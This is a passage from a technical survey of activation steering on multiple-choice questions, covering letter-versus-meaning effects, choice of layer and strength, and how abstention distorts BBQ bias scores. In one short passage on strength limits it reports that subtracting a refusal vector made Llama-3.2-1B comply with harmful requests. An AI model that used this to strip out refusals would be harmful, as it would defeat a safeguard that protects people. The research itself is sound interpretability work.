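In these reassignments A always stayed in the first row, so the vector might have been following the row. Gao and colleagues therefore varied the row order separately and also replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, which made 108 combinations. The letter had a larger effect than the row in all four models.

Changing the option labels weakened the effect everywhere. In Mistral, it fell from 4.68 with A, B and C to 0.97 with X, Y and Z and 0.32 with numbers. The vector seems to act mainly on the tokens used to build it, and more weakly on the labels that come first, second or third in another set.

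A model that misread the new answer key could produce a similar pattern. The unsteered models averaged only 47 to 51% accuracy on the task, where guessing would give 33%. But the result held when Gao and colleagues kept only the 309 pairs that a model had answered correctly under all six letterings. Averaged over the full set of combinations, the letter effect on those pairs was 1.46 and the meaning effect was 1.03.

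### The small component that moves the letters

Gao and colleagues wanted to find which part of the vector changed the letters' logits. For each of many training prompts, they calculated the direction in the residual stream that most efficiently raises one letter's logit over another's. These directions were similar enough across prompts that a subspace of between 4 and 16 dimensions captured more than 90% of their squared length. The researchers then split each steering vector into the part inside this subspace and the part outside it.

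The part of the steering vector inside the subspace had 15.4% of the vector's squared length and kept 96.3% of the letter effect, while the part outside had the other 84.6% and kept 1.0%. Random vectors confined to the same subspace had far less effect on the letter gap, so the effect must depend on the steering vector's particular direction within it.

After reassignment, the full vector moved the gap between the intended meanings by 0.018 in option probability, and the outside part moved it by only 0.006. The outside part is therefore not a clean vector for meaning, and deleting the letter component removes the main effect without revealing a stronger one.

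A vector that contains no information about social norms can reproduce the pattern. Gao and colleagues built one by averaging the directions that raise the target's old letter over its rival's and scaling the result to the length of the steering vector. Its letter effect was almost twice the steering vector's. A vector that simply promotes a letter should therefore score high under the original lettering.

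The problem also occurs with methods other than CAA. Gao and colleagues repeated the test with a method that adds vectors to selected attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between token positions. In the three models where this method worked under the original lettering, the old letters again gained under every reassignment, while the effect on meaning ranged from −3.05 to 1.71.

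### Where the vector follows meaning

Qwen2.5-7B was an exception on NormBank, with an average meaning effect of 2.20 and an average letter effect of 1.55 over the 108 combinations. On MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, under all five reassignments Qwen followed meaning while the other three models followed the letters.

Qwen was also the most accurate model on MNLI under some letterings, which suggests that vectors follow meaning when a model is good at the task. Gemma's results count against this explanation, because its vectors followed the letters more strongly than any other model's, even though its accuracy of 64 to 67% was within Qwen's range of 61 to 83%.

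Social Chemistry 101, whose labels rate actions as bad, ok or good, gave the opposite result from NormBank. Averaged over the four models, the meaning effect was positive and larger than the letter effect under all five reassignments. But this experiment also used pairs that did not share a context, a higher steering strength and, in three of the four models, an earlier layer. The layer alone might explain the difference, because the meaning effect was also larger on NormBank when the vector was added halfway through the models.

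Vectors for two-option questions can also pass this test. Gao and colleagues tested the hallucination and refusal vectors that Panickssery and colleagues had published for Llama 2 by swapping the letters A and B. The vectors kept 94 to 110% of their effect. If they had followed the letters, the effect would have reversed.

Mixing the letters during construction should help, because a letter that stands for the target only half the time largely cancels out of the average. When Gao and colleagues averaged vectors built under all six letterings, letter-following weakened in every model, although in Mistral it remained slightly stronger than meaning-following. The test is still necessary with balanced letters. Tan and colleagues randomised A and B when building their vectors and still found that many vectors worked much better when the target had one particular letter, which varied between datasets.

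### The model's existing favourite

A vector can pass every test of lettering and still fail to promote the intended answer, because it may favour whichever answer the model already prefers. Yu and colleagues develop this idea in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*. An answer basin is the set of all texts a model could write that give the same answer, and its mass is their total probability. On a lettered question, an answer's mass is its letter's share of the total probability of the listed letters.

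The hypothesis is that the model's internal state after an answer reflects how much probability the model gives that answer, along a direction that is similar for all questions. Models usually give correct answers more probability than wrong ones. A vector made by subtracting the states after wrong answers from the states after correct ones may therefore largely represent the difference between more and less probable answers, and adding it should help whichever answer was most probable before steering.

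In the terms of the previous section, the push on an option would rise with its starting probability. The simplest version is sᵢ = c · log pᵢ, with c positive. Steering then raises each probability to the power 1 + αc and rescales the results to sum to one. This is the same as lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how strongly a model concentrates on its top choices. With αc = 1, options at 60%, 20%, 15% and 5% move to 85%, 9%, 5% and 1%. If B, the 20% option, were the target, it would lose more than half its probability, and no positive strength could make it overtake A. The hypothesis predicts only the ordering of the gains, not this exact formula.

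Yu and colleagues tested the prediction in Gemma-3-4B-PT on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, and SafetyBench, a set of questions about safety. They built one vector for each dataset, from 100 BBQ questions and 300 SafetyBench questions. The model already gave the correct answer more probability than the wrong one on all of these questions, so the examples could not be used to distinguish "correct" from "more probable".

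The test questions could show whether the vector favored the correct answer or the answer that started ahead, because the correct answer started ahead on half of them and the wrong answer did on the rest. The researchers added the same vector on both halves and measured the change in the average log probability per token of each answer's text. On both datasets, the answer that had started ahead gained more, whether it was correct or wrong.

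Yu and colleagues built one set of "correct minus wrong" vectors from questions where the model preferred the wrong answer and another from questions where it preferred the right one. In a two-dimensional projection, the two sets of vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, although the labels were the same.

They also trained a linear classifier to pick the more probable answer from pairs of wrong answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions, the classifier for Qwen2.5-7B picked the correct answer 78% of the time, even though its training data included no correct answers. A direction for probability can therefore account for much of the accuracy that researchers might attribute to a direction for correctness.

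The steering result comes from only one small model and two datasets. Each comparison is between one correct and one wrong answer, so the result does not show what happens to a third option. The questions on which a model prefers a wrong answer may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as being harder or badly worded. The protocol does not describe a control with random vectors. Shafran and Geva found that random vectors also sent most of the added probability to tokens that were already likely, so some of the reversal might occur with any vector.

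### Weighing the two accounts

The two accounts are compatible, because a vector can push particular letters and also amplify the model's preferences. One way to combine them is to write the push on an option as a sum:

sᵢ = (letter part) + (meaning part) + c · log pᵢ

Neither account alone can explain the other's main result. On NormBank, the old target letter gained on its old rival in 94 to 98% of pairs after each reassignment. If the vectors had only amplified the favourite, which letter gained would have depended on which answer was ahead. Yu and colleagues scored the text of each answer in a prompt without letters, so a preference for a letter cannot explain their reversal.

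The difference may also come from how the two groups built their vectors. Gao and colleagues recorded activations just before the answer and contrasted situations, while Yu and colleagues recorded them at the end of the answer and contrasted right answers with wrong ones. Each account could hold mainly for vectors built with that group's method.

The predictions differ from one another once the test varies both whether the target starts ahead of or behind its rival and whether it keeps its old letter or takes the rival's. The table shows whether the target gains or loses relative to that rival.

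| Target starts | Target's letter | Vector follows meaning | Vector follows letter | Vector follows favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Old | Gains | Gains | Gains |
| Behind | Old | Gains | Gains | Loses |
| Ahead | Rival's | Gains | Loses | Gains |
| Behind | Rival's | Gains | Loses | Loses |

An experiment to separate them would build a vector by each recipe, freeze both vectors, and test each one in all four conditions on questions with at least three options. It would record the change in every option's logit and fit the three-part formula to those changes. Repeating the test with random vectors of the same length would show how large c is under an arbitrary disturbance.

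Whether the target starts ahead of the other options should not depend only on which questions the researcher picks. Adding a short hint to a question can move the target from behind to ahead while the question and its options stay the same, so each question serves as its own control. Gao and colleagues should already have much of the necessary data, since they ran every test pair with and without steering under all six ways of assigning letters to the options.

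For lettered questions, there is currently much stronger evidence that the vector follows an option's letter than that it follows the model's favourite option. The evidence for letter-following covers four models, two datasets and two steering methods, and it includes random controls. But favourite-following would matter more for studies that try to change a model's answer, because the model in those studies always starts out preferring another option to the target.

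### Checks to run before tuning

Researchers usually choose the layer and strength that give the target the highest score. If each option keeps the same letter while they compare settings, they may select the setting at which the model responds most strongly to a letter. The following checks need only one provisional layer and strength, fixed in advance.

1. Record the probability of every option without steering, under every lettering in the test. Confirm that the model beats guessing each time and can read the answer key. Gao and colleagues asked nine simple questions about each key and required at least eight correct answers, and 62 of their 72 combinations of model, lettering and alphabet passed.

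2. Inspect the examples behind the vector. Each answer should appear equally often under each letter, each rival should have equal weight in the contrast, and the target examples should match the others in topic, length and difficulty.

3. Freeze the vector and reassign the letters. Three options have six possible letterings. Four have 24, of which four rotations are enough to give every answer every letter once. Vary the row order separately if possible.

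4. Report questions on which the target started ahead separately from those on which it started behind. An average over both can hide a reversal.

5. Put several random vectors of the same length through the same tests. Gao and colleagues used five.

6. Calculate the change in every option's logit, including those that played no part in the contrast. If C rises relative to the other off-target options whenever B does, even after the letters change, the two answers probably overlap in meaning. If the gain stays with a letter while the answers move, the vector is following the letter.

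7. Set the pass mark before looking at the results. A demanding one would require the target to gain on each rival under every lettering, including when it starts behind, and by more than it does with any of the random vectors.

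## Choosing the layer, token position and strength

After deciding how to compute the steering vector, a researcher must choose the layer and token positions at which to add it, and its strength α. A common approach is to fix α at 1, find the layer where the vector has the largest effect on the target, and then tune α at that layer. This can miss the best combination, because the best value of each setting depends on the other two. It can also select a combination that produces the largest gain for the target but mainly changes the model's preference among answer letters.

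### How the settings interact

Steering vectors differ in length, so the same α can produce very different interventions. For ten concepts in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, Billa reports vectors between 2.4 and 149 units long. A single concept's vector also changes in length from layer to layer, so a sweep over layers at α = 1 compares vector lengths as well as layers.

The layer determines how the vector reaches the logits. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the steered logits of a transformer as

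logits = W · norm(h + αv + R(α))

where W is the unembedding, h is the residual stream at the injection layer, and R(α) is the sum of everything that the later layers add. If the researcher adds the vector after the last layer, R(α) is zero. The vector then acts directly on the letters and, apart from the normalisation, changes each letter's logit by the same amount on every question.

If the researcher adds the vector at an earlier layer, the later layers can transform it differently on each question. A vector for "expected" can then make the model more likely to choose whichever letter stands for "expected" on that question, as long as the vector enters before the model matches meanings to letters. The later processing also makes the effect on the other options harder to predict.

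Token position limits the choice of layer. A vector added at a token before the answer can affect the answer only through attention in later layers. Adding it at an early layer leaves many layers that can carry its effect forward, while adding it after the last layer has no effect on the answer, however large α is. Adding a vector at every token of a long prompt also disturbs the model more than adding it at one token with the same α.

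### Putting strengths on one scale

A simple remedy for the differences in length is to express strength as a fraction of the typical activation:

relative strength = α · (length of v) / (typical length of h)

The typical length of an activation can be the median over a few hundred held-out prompts, measured at the same layer and token position. The first token of the prompt is best left out because its activation is often far longer than the rest.

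Suppose the vector is 4 units long at layer 10, where the median activation is 20 units long, and 30 units long at layer 22, where the median is 100. At α = 1, the relative strengths are 20% and 30%. Steering at 20% in both layers requires an α of 1 at layer 10 and 0.67 at layer 22. If the vector is at right angles to the activation, a relative strength of 20% turns the activation by about 11 degrees. A relative strength of 100% turns it by 45 degrees, and normalisation then shrinks the original content by 29%.

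Published values of α mean little without these lengths. Tang and colleagues went up to α = 400 and Gao and colleagues used 0.8 for their main experiments, but we can't tell from these values which group disturbed its models more.

When Gao and colleagues compared layers, they rescaled each vector to the length it had at 75% of the model's depth. This removes differences in vector length, but the residual stream usually grows with depth, so a vector of fixed length is a larger fraction of the activation in earlier layers. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) kept their vectors at their natural lengths so they could use similar values of α at every layer. This works if the vectors grow with depth about as fast as the activations, which is easy to check with the formula.

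Layers also differ in how strongly they respond. Billa added random vectors 1% as long as the activation to Gemma-2-2B and measured how far the logits moved per unit of vector length. On arithmetic prompts, this sensitivity fell from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24, then rose to 1,469 at layer 25, the last layer. So although scaling gives a fair grid of strengths, the researcher still has to test them at each layer.

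### Moving the correct answer from A to B

Tang and colleagues varied all three settings in their study of answer-position bias, in which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct writes its own questions. They added the vector either at the question's final token, usually a question mark, or at the token before it. At both positions they tested 27 layers, a range of strengths, and both the average-difference vector and the classifier's direction.

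The table gives their results for the 200 cases in which the unsteered model had put the correct answer at A.

| Token | Vector | Where it worked best | Moves to B | Moves to C and D, average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate | Average difference | Layers 11–14 | up to 16% | 3–6% |
| Final | Average difference | Layer 6 | 16% | 6% |
| Final | Classifier | Early layers | about 16% | over 10% |

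The three settings are equally good at moving answers to B, but they differ in the share of all moves that went to B. That share was 57 to 73% at the penultimate token. At the final token, it was about 57% with the average difference and less than 45% with the classifier. At the penultimate token, the classifier was less effective than the average difference and moved more answers to C and D. In all of these settings, well over half of the answers did not move to another letter.

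The highest rate of moves to B was 22.2%, at the penultimate token with the average difference, layer 13 and α = 400. The off-target rate at that setting is unknown. Tang and colleagues plotted the trade-off at each layer's "optimal" strength without defining the term, and the plot stops at 16% for B. A rate measured on 200 cases should be a multiple of 0.5%, so 22.2% suggests that they excluded some steered outputs from the count, perhaps because the model had not produced a usable answer.

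Random vectors of the same length moved 8 to 10% of the cases to B, so perhaps 12 to 14 percentage points of the 22.2% are due to the steering vector's direction. The random control covers only moves to B, but given how many there were, random vectors might also account for much of the 3 to 6% that went to C and to D.

Moves to B generally increased with the steering strength α when the vector was the average difference at the penultimate token, but often levelled off or fell when it was the classifier's direction. A larger α therefore could not make up for a worse vector.

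The advantage of the penultimate token is surprising, because in most models a classifier could predict the answer's position best from the final token. Tang and colleagues suggest that a question mark's activation varies too little between questions to yield a useful vector. The best token for predicting the answer is therefore not always the best one to steer.

Some moves to B also produced faulty questions or answers. In one case, the model kept a question about the heat needed to melt a substance and all four options in the same order, but changed the answer key from "heat of fusion" to "latent heat". In another, it asked for the world's largest island but listed four oceans. It also offered 90°, 180°, 270° and 360° as solutions to cos(q) = 0.5, none of which is correct. Steering sometimes produced nonsensical symbols at the injection point, after which the text became coherent again.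 Tang and colleagues give these examples but don't count how often such errors occurred, so the share of moves that left a sound question is unknown.

The study describes no separate set of cases for choosing the settings, and using the same cases to choose settings and measure results makes the best result look better than it is. If the true rate were 16% at every layer, the highest of 27 independent estimates from 200 cases each would average about 21%. The inflation is probably smaller here, because every layer was tested on the same cases. The good results also cluster in neighbouring layers, which is unlikely to happen by chance alone. The study covers only one model and one direction of steering, and its best layer may not be the best for a model that answers questions instead of writing them.

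### The best layer for the target may be the best layer for letters

Gao and colleagues repeated their NormBank test at four depths, reassigning the letters while keeping the vector fixed. The table shows how much steering changed the gap between the target's probability and its rival's, averaged over four models. The meaning column is calculated from their other figures.

| Depth | Target's gain, original letters | Letter effect, new letters | Meaning effect, new letters |
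|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.238 | 0.065 | 0.126 |
| 62.5% | 0.241 | 0.130 | 0.032 |
| 75% | 0.305 | 0.215 | −0.021 |
| 87.5% | 0.171 | 0.160 | −0.048 |

A researcher who tuned the layer on the original letters would choose 75% depth, where the letter effect is also largest. After the letters are reassigned, the vector at that depth no longer favours the intended meaning. Another test in the same paper found a meaning effect of about +0.02 there, so the effect is best treated as roughly zero. At 50% depth, the target's gain is 22% smaller, but about half of it stays with the intended meaning when its letter changes.

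This fits what we know about how models answer lettered questions, since the key layer for selecting the letter in Olmo 7B Instruct was also three quarters of the way through. A vector added after the model has matched answers to letters can do little except favour a letter. However, the letter effect overtook the meaning effect at different depths in different models, by 62.5% of the way through in Llama and Mistral and later in Qwen and Gemma.

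The vectors in this comparison had equal lengths but probably not equal relative strengths, so steering at 50% depth may have disturbed the model more. Gao and colleagues did not test layers before the halfway point, where the meaning effect could be even larger or could vanish.

They normally recorded the vector just before the answer, after the model had read the options. When they instead recorded it at the end of the scenario, before the question and options, and still added it at the usual place, the letter effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004. But this weakened steering overall, because the meaning effect also fell, from 0.017 to 0.007, and the total change in the options' probabilities shrank by about 92%. Scaling the new vector to the usual vector's length did not restore the letter effect, nor did adding it at the end of the scenario.

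The new vector therefore had little effect on the letters mainly because it had little effect overall. But the test used only the layer at 75% depth, where even the usual vector has almost no meaning effect. A vector recorded before the options and added at 50% depth might do better, and this would be easy to test.

### Predicting a good layer

Testing every layer takes a lot of compute, so several groups have looked for faster ways to choose one. Billa's Linear Accessibility Profile gives three measurements for each layer. The main one applies the unembedding to the residual stream at that layer and counts how often the correct answer is already the top token. The second trains a small neural network to correct the residual stream before the unembedding and records how much accuracy improves. A large improvement means that the information is present, but in a form that a simple vector probably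 cannot use. The third is the sensitivity to small random vectors described above.

On Gemma-2-2B, the unembedding accuracy was zero in layers 0 to 15 for all five task families and rose sharply in layers 18 to 24. Steering followed the same pattern. Billa's vector for changing "London" answers to "Paris" had no effect at layer 13, the usual middle-layer choice, but with the vector applied at layer 22, the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

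Choosing the layer with the highest accuracy, excluding the last layer, gave at least 99.6% of the best possible gain for every family. The last layer had to be excluded because, for geography, it had the highest accuracy but gave only 0.1% of the best gain. The simpler rule of always steering at the second-to-last layer gave between 79 and 100% of the best gain, so most of the benefit on this model came from steering late. A trained classifier was a poor guide to choosing the layer, because it could identify the target prompts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including those where steering had no effect.

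The profile may be more useful for deciding whether to steer at all. Across 24 concepts with two answers each, the highest accuracy at any layer predicted the largest steering gain well in five models (rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91). Billa suggests giving up on this kind of vector if accuracy is below 5% at every layer, and going ahead if it exceeds 10% at any layer. Part of the correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Among concepts whose highest accuracy was above 10%, the correlation was about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but at least 0.84 in the other three models.

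Billa also measured each vector's collateral damage by applying it to 50 unrelated prompts and calculating the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Across concepts in Gemma-2-2B, longer vectors almost always did more damage (rank correlation 0.96), which is another reason to compare settings by relative strength.

Efficiency, the target's gain divided by the damage, was much higher at the recommended layer than at the middle layer for most families. But a vector that barely raises its target can also have a high efficiency. The vector for odd and even numbers raised its target by only 0.006 and had an efficiency of 3.4, while the one for continents raised its target by 0.198 and had an efficiency of 3.3. Researchers should therefore set a minimum gain before comparing efficiencies.

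The profile has a more serious weakness on lettered questions. Billa's answers were words, so a layer where the unembedding produced "Paris" also represented the meaning. If the answer is "C", the same measurement finds the layer where the letter is readable, and Gao and colleagues' results suggest that adding a vector there mostly shifts the model's preference among letters. A researcher could apply the profile to the words of the answers instead, but nobody has tested whether this finds layers where steering acts on meaning.

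Other methods choose a layer from the examples used to build the vector. *TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) takes the difference between the wanted and unwanted activations for each example and treats each difference as a point. It scores a layer by the total length of the shortest network of lines that connects these points, and steers at the layer where this length is greatest. This needs no trial runs of steering. The paper also shows that the choice of layer matters. On Llama-8B-Instruct, steering towards conscientiousness helped at layer 15, did almost nothing at early layers, and at some layers was worse than no steering.

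The evidence for the score is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with LayerNavigator, an earlier method for finding layers where the two groups of activations are far apart and the differences point the same way. Across 15 combinations of model and number of steered layers, the main version of their score did better in seven, worse in seven and the same in one. A variant that ignores the lengths of the differences did better in ten and worse in four, although they justify their method by saying that earlier scores neglect those lengths.

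Nguyen and colleagues also found that the format of the examples can split the cloud in two, because the wanted answer has one label in some examples and the other in the rest. The gap between the halves adds to the network's length, so the score might favour a layer where the labels are far apart. As a partial check for this, they report the longest line's share of the total length.

### Whether to use one layer for every question

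A single layer may not suit every question. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, steered two chat models on 13 sets of two-option questions. They measured how steeply the gap between the two answers' log probabilities rose with α, and found the layer with the steepest rise for each question. Using each question's own layer instead of the best single layer for its dataset increased the average slope by 55% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and by 86% in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. The best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers away from the dataset's best layer in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen.

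Those gains require knowing the best layer in advance. Gadgil and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict it from the text of the question. With CAA vectors, the predicted layers increased the average slope by 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen, well short of the gains from using the best layers. The share of questions on which steering worked in the right direction rose from 75 to 85% in Llama, but only from 83 to 85% in Qwen. The method also improved average results when the prompts included text encouraging or discouraging the behaviour.

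The study used only two options, so it can't show whether choosing the layer for each question reduces off-target effects. It could increase them, because the network learns to find the layer where steering moves the target most, and if each answer always has the same letter, that may be the layer where steering most changes the model's preference for letters. A study with several options could train the network on the target's gain averaged over different assignments of letters to answers, with a penalty for off-target effects. Its random controls would have to use the same predicted layers, or the steered runs would have an unfair advantage.

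For most multiple-choice studies, one fixed layer is the better starting point because it is easier to check. Choosing a layer for each question is worthwhile if the results on held-out questions differ widely and researchers can predict the best layer from the question.

### Choosing the strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the steering strength α in two steps. The researcher first finds the largest α at which the model still works normally and excludes everything above it. Signs of failure include probability collapsing onto a few tokens and outputs that no longer depend on the prompt. From the remaining values, the researcher then chooses the one that makes the target most likely while keeping quality loss within a set limit, such as a maximum increase in cross-entropy on ordinary text.

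The upper limit on steering strength can be close to the useful range. In Billa's test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, subtracting a refusal vector at layer 13 with a strength of 0.5 made the model comply with harmful requests, but at 2 or more its text degenerated into repetition. The limit also differs between prompts, so it should be measured on a varied set of questions.

With several options, the two-step rule also needs a limit on how far each off-target option can move from its proportional baseline. In the earlier example with pushes of −1, 1, 0.6 and −0.2, suppose the quality budget allows strengths up to 2. The rule selects α = 2, which gives B 71% and C 24%, though C's proportional baseline is only about 5%. If the researcher also required every off-target option to stay within ten percentage points of its baseline, the largest allowed strength would be about α = 0.5, where B reaches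 only 35%. It then makes more sense to change the layer or the contrast than to keep adjusting α.

In 2024, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots used two simple filters for collapsed settings when they searched over layers and strengths in Llama 2 7B Chat. They discarded any setting at which more than 5% of the outputs were not valid answers, and any at which one answer made up more than 95% of the valid outputs, such as 197 Bs and 3 As. Without steering, the model never gave an invalid answer.

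The second filter works only if the target's letter varies across questions. In their data, the answer that matched the behaviour was A about half the time and B the other half, so a model that always chose B would score about 50%. If the target is B on every question, perfect steering and collapse onto B produce the same answers. With four options, the researcher should rotate the letters so that each one is the target on a quarter of the questions. A vector that steers toward the target's meaning rather than its letter will then produce a mixture of letters.

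Even then, a limit of 95% is lenient, because a model that answers B on 90% of the questions regardless of their content would pass. A stricter check measures how much each letter's probability varies between questions. If the variation nearly disappears as α rises, the vector has begun to override the question.

### A joint sweep on held-out questions

The following procedure assumes that the vector has passed the checks on its examples and answer key. The numbers are starting points.

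1. Split the questions into three sets, one to build the vectors, one to choose the settings and one for the final test. Van der Weij and colleagues used 500, 200 and about 300 questions per behaviour. Keep questions that share a scenario in the same set, as Gao and colleagues did.

2. Fix the grid in advance. Six depths from 25 to 90% of the model, two token positions, and relative strengths of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80% make 60 settings. Build a separate vector for each layer and position. The low strengths are necessary because an off-target option can rise and fall again before the target reaches its peak.

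3. Run every setting on the second set of questions under four rotations of the letters. With 200 questions, this takes 48,000 runs of one token each. Record the probability of every option and the total for the list, and run several random vectors at the same relative strengths.

4. Discard settings with more than 5% invalid answers, with one letter on more than 95% of the questions, or with letter probabilities that hardly vary between questions.

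5. Discard settings that exceed the limits for damage to unrelated text or for off-target effects. Choose both limits before looking at the results.

6. For each remaining setting, find the lettering under which the target gains least, and subtract the average gain from random vectors under that lettering. Choose the setting with the highest result. If several are close, prefer one whose neighbours in the grid also do well, and then the one with the lowest strength.

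7. Freeze the layer, position and strength, and run the third set once. If the gain is much smaller than before, report the smaller figure and do not return to the grid with the same test questions.

If the full grid takes too long to run, the researcher can start with two ways of assigning letters to the options and fewer questions, then run the full test around the most promising settings. Starting with a single layer or a single strength saves more time, but it brings back the problem the sweep is meant to solve.

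Some patterns in the results point to a bad setting even if the target's average gain is large:

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The target gains under the original letters and loses under others | The vector favours a letter | An earlier layer, or a vector built with balanced letters |
| The letters' probabilities are almost the same on every question | The vector overrides the question | A lower strength |
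| Random vectors produce much of the gain | The model is reacting to any disturbance | A lower strength or a less sensitive layer |
| The old favourite falls and all the other options rise | The vector mainly suppresses the favourite | A contrast with all the rivals |
| One layer works and its neighbours do not | Chance, or an unstable layer | More questions before accepting the result |
| The model rewrites the question or the options | The vector changes content as well as the choice | A lower strength or another token position |

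## When one of the options is "unknown"

The previous section's limits on off-target effects treat all off-target options alike. Options for declining to answer, such as "unknown" or "I don't know", need separate attention because many scores exclude questions the model abstains on. If steering moves answers to "unknown", such a score can improve without any change in how the model chooses among the other answers.

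### How abstaining changes a score

Every question in BBQ, the social-bias benchmark from the answer-basin experiments, has an option to abstain. One example in *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) offers "The British friend", "The Japanese friend" and "Can't answer". Abstaining is correct in ambiguous items, where the context does not contain enough information to choose a person, and wrong in disambiguated items, where it does.

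BBQ has a separate bias score for each type. The disambiguated score ignores abstentions. It is twice the share of the remaining answers that match the stereotype, minus one, so 0 means balance and 1 means that every answer matches the stereotype. The ambiguous score is the same quantity multiplied by the error rate. As Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, point out, every answer other than "unknown" is an error on an ambiguous item, so the error rate is simply the rate at which the model answers:

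ambiguous score = answer rate × (2 × stereotype share − 1)

The table applies this formula to 100 ambiguous items.

| | Unknown | Matches stereotype | Goes against it | Stereotype share | Ambiguous score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 10 | 60 | 30 | 67% | 0.30 |
| Fewer answers, same preference | 55 | 30 | 15 | 67% | 0.15 |
| Fewer answers, stronger preference | 70 | 24 | 6 | 80% | 0.18 |

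Both steered models score better than the original, although one is as inclined towards the stereotype as before and the other is more inclined. A model that always abstains scores zero. *MASCRDM* (2026), which uses the same formulas, treats a score near zero as a sign of balanced behaviour.

Multiplying by the answer rate makes sense because a model that abstains on an ambiguous item has given the right answer. But a lower score does not show that the model's preference has weakened.

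Leaving out the abstentions creates a different problem, because the stereotype share then depends on which questions the model answers. Suppose a model follows the stereotype on 80% of the questions in one half of a test and 50% in the other, or 65% overall. If steering makes it abstain on the first half, its stereotype share falls to 50%, even though its answers to the second half haven't changed. Accuracy on answered questions can change in the same way.

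### Steering against stereotypes

Li and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models with up to 7 billion parameters on 28,824 BBQ items in 11 categories. They built their steering vector by subtracting the average activation for non-stereotype options from the average for stereotype options. In most experiments, they subtracted α times each activation's component along this vector, rather than adding the same vector to every activation. Setting α to 1 removes the component, and setting it to 8, their main setting, reverses the component and makes it seven times as long.

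Many answers moved to "unknown", although the contrast did not include it. For six categories, the table shows how many of 250 ambiguous and 250 disambiguated items moved.

| Category | Ambiguous items moved to "unknown" | Disambiguated items moved to "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 199 | 208 |
| Gender identity | 69 | 82 |
| Physical appearance | 34 | 11 |
| Disability status | 25 | 3 |
| Age | 11 | 1 |
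| Nationality | 8 | 7 |
| All six | 346 of 1,500 (23.1%) | 312 of 1,500 (20.8%) |

Li and colleagues conclude that the vector makes the model abstain almost uniformly, whether or not abstaining is correct. This fits the averages but not every category. Religion and gender identity account for 93% of the moves to "unknown" on disambiguated items, where abstaining is wrong. For physical appearance, disability and age, most of the moves were on ambiguous items, where abstaining is correct.

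Religion is the clearest failure. The paper reports that accuracy on disambiguated religion items fell from 0.484 to 0.084. The appendix describes 0.484 as the unsteered mean, apparently across categories, so the exact fall for religion is uncertain. But 0.084 is far below the one third expected from random guessing among three options.

The counts also depend on which items the researchers sampled. On the full set of age items, the "unknown" rate rose from 2.1% to 34.8% for ambiguous items and from 0% to 9.4% for disambiguated ones, much more than in the sample. Accuracy on the disambiguated items fell from 65.4% to 47.5%. At most 9.4 points of that fall can come from the model switching to "unknown", so at least 8.5 points must come from it switching to the wrong person.

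Two of the paper's examples show how steering can make "unknown" the model's choice. Each option's score is the average log probability of its tokens. On a question about which friend was a religious extremist, steering raised the score of "Not known" from −18.2 to −6.9 and lowered the scores of both friends. On a question about who probably had an okay memory, steering lowered all three scores. "Can't be determined" ended up highest because it fell least, from −4.84 to −5.15, while "My son" fell from −4.80 to −5.82 and "My grandma" from −4.80 to −7.75.

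The measured effect also depends on how the options are scored. On one sample of 600 items, steering raised the "unknown" rate by 20.2 percentage points when Li and colleagues averaged the log probabilities of an option's tokens, but by only 2.1 points when they summed them.

### Separating preference from the answer rate

With the main setting in Qwen2.5-7B, the ambiguous score fell in all 11 categories, by 0.143 on average. The disambiguated score fell in only eight, and the average fall was 0.020. For three categories, the table divides the ambiguous score by the answer rate to show how strongly the remaining answers favoured the stereotype.

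| Category | Ambiguous score | Answer rate | Score divided by answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.075 → 0.072 | 85% → 49% | 0.089 → 0.148 |
| Age | 0.344 → 0.101 | 98% → 65% | 0.351 → 0.155 |
| Nationality | 0.112 → 0.011 | 91% → 87% | 0.123 → 0.013 |

For religion, the published score hardly changed, but the remaining answers favoured the stereotype much more strongly. For nationality, abstention accounted for little of the improvement. By the same calculation, the lower answer rate alone explains about 30% of the total fall in the ambiguous score across all 11 categories. The remaining answers became less stereotyped in every category except religion.

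Some of that change may still come from which questions the model stopped answering. In one test, steering appeared to worsen the disambiguated score from 0.029 to 0.115. Li and colleagues then reweighted the answered items to match the original mix of question templates, which lowered the steered score to 0.068. The change in mix therefore explained more than half of the apparent worsening.

The paper also uses a simpler measure, the share of items on which the model picks the option labelled as the stereotype. For age, among ambiguous items that the model answered, this share rose from 53% to 61%, while BBQ's own score fell. The labels probably explain the difference. On the question about an okay memory, the paper labels "My grandma" as the stereotype option, although the stereotype would favour the son. BBQ's formula reverses the labels for positively worded questions, but the simpler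 measure apparently does not.

The main setting, which Li and colleagues call a stress test, is not typical. Across 99 combinations of settings, the change in answer rate explained a median of 4% of the change in the simpler measure. It explained more than half of the change in 17% of combinations and more than all of it in 11%. In Llama-3.2-3B, the answer rate did not move in four of six categories, and the disambiguated score fell in all six. But a lower score did not always mean less bias. In five of the six categories, the score ended up further from zero than it started because the model now favoured answers that went against the stereotype. In one of them, it moved from 0.083 to −0.381.

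For anyone using CAA, the most relevant comparison is with ordinary addition. On age items, adding the average-difference vector lowered the stereotype rate by 2.6 percentage points, and almost none of that drop came from the model switching to "unknown". This result covers one category at one strength, so it does not show that addition avoids the problem in general. Li and colleagues also propose a direction built from the gradients of the option logits. In Qwen, this direction moved far fewer answers to "unknown".

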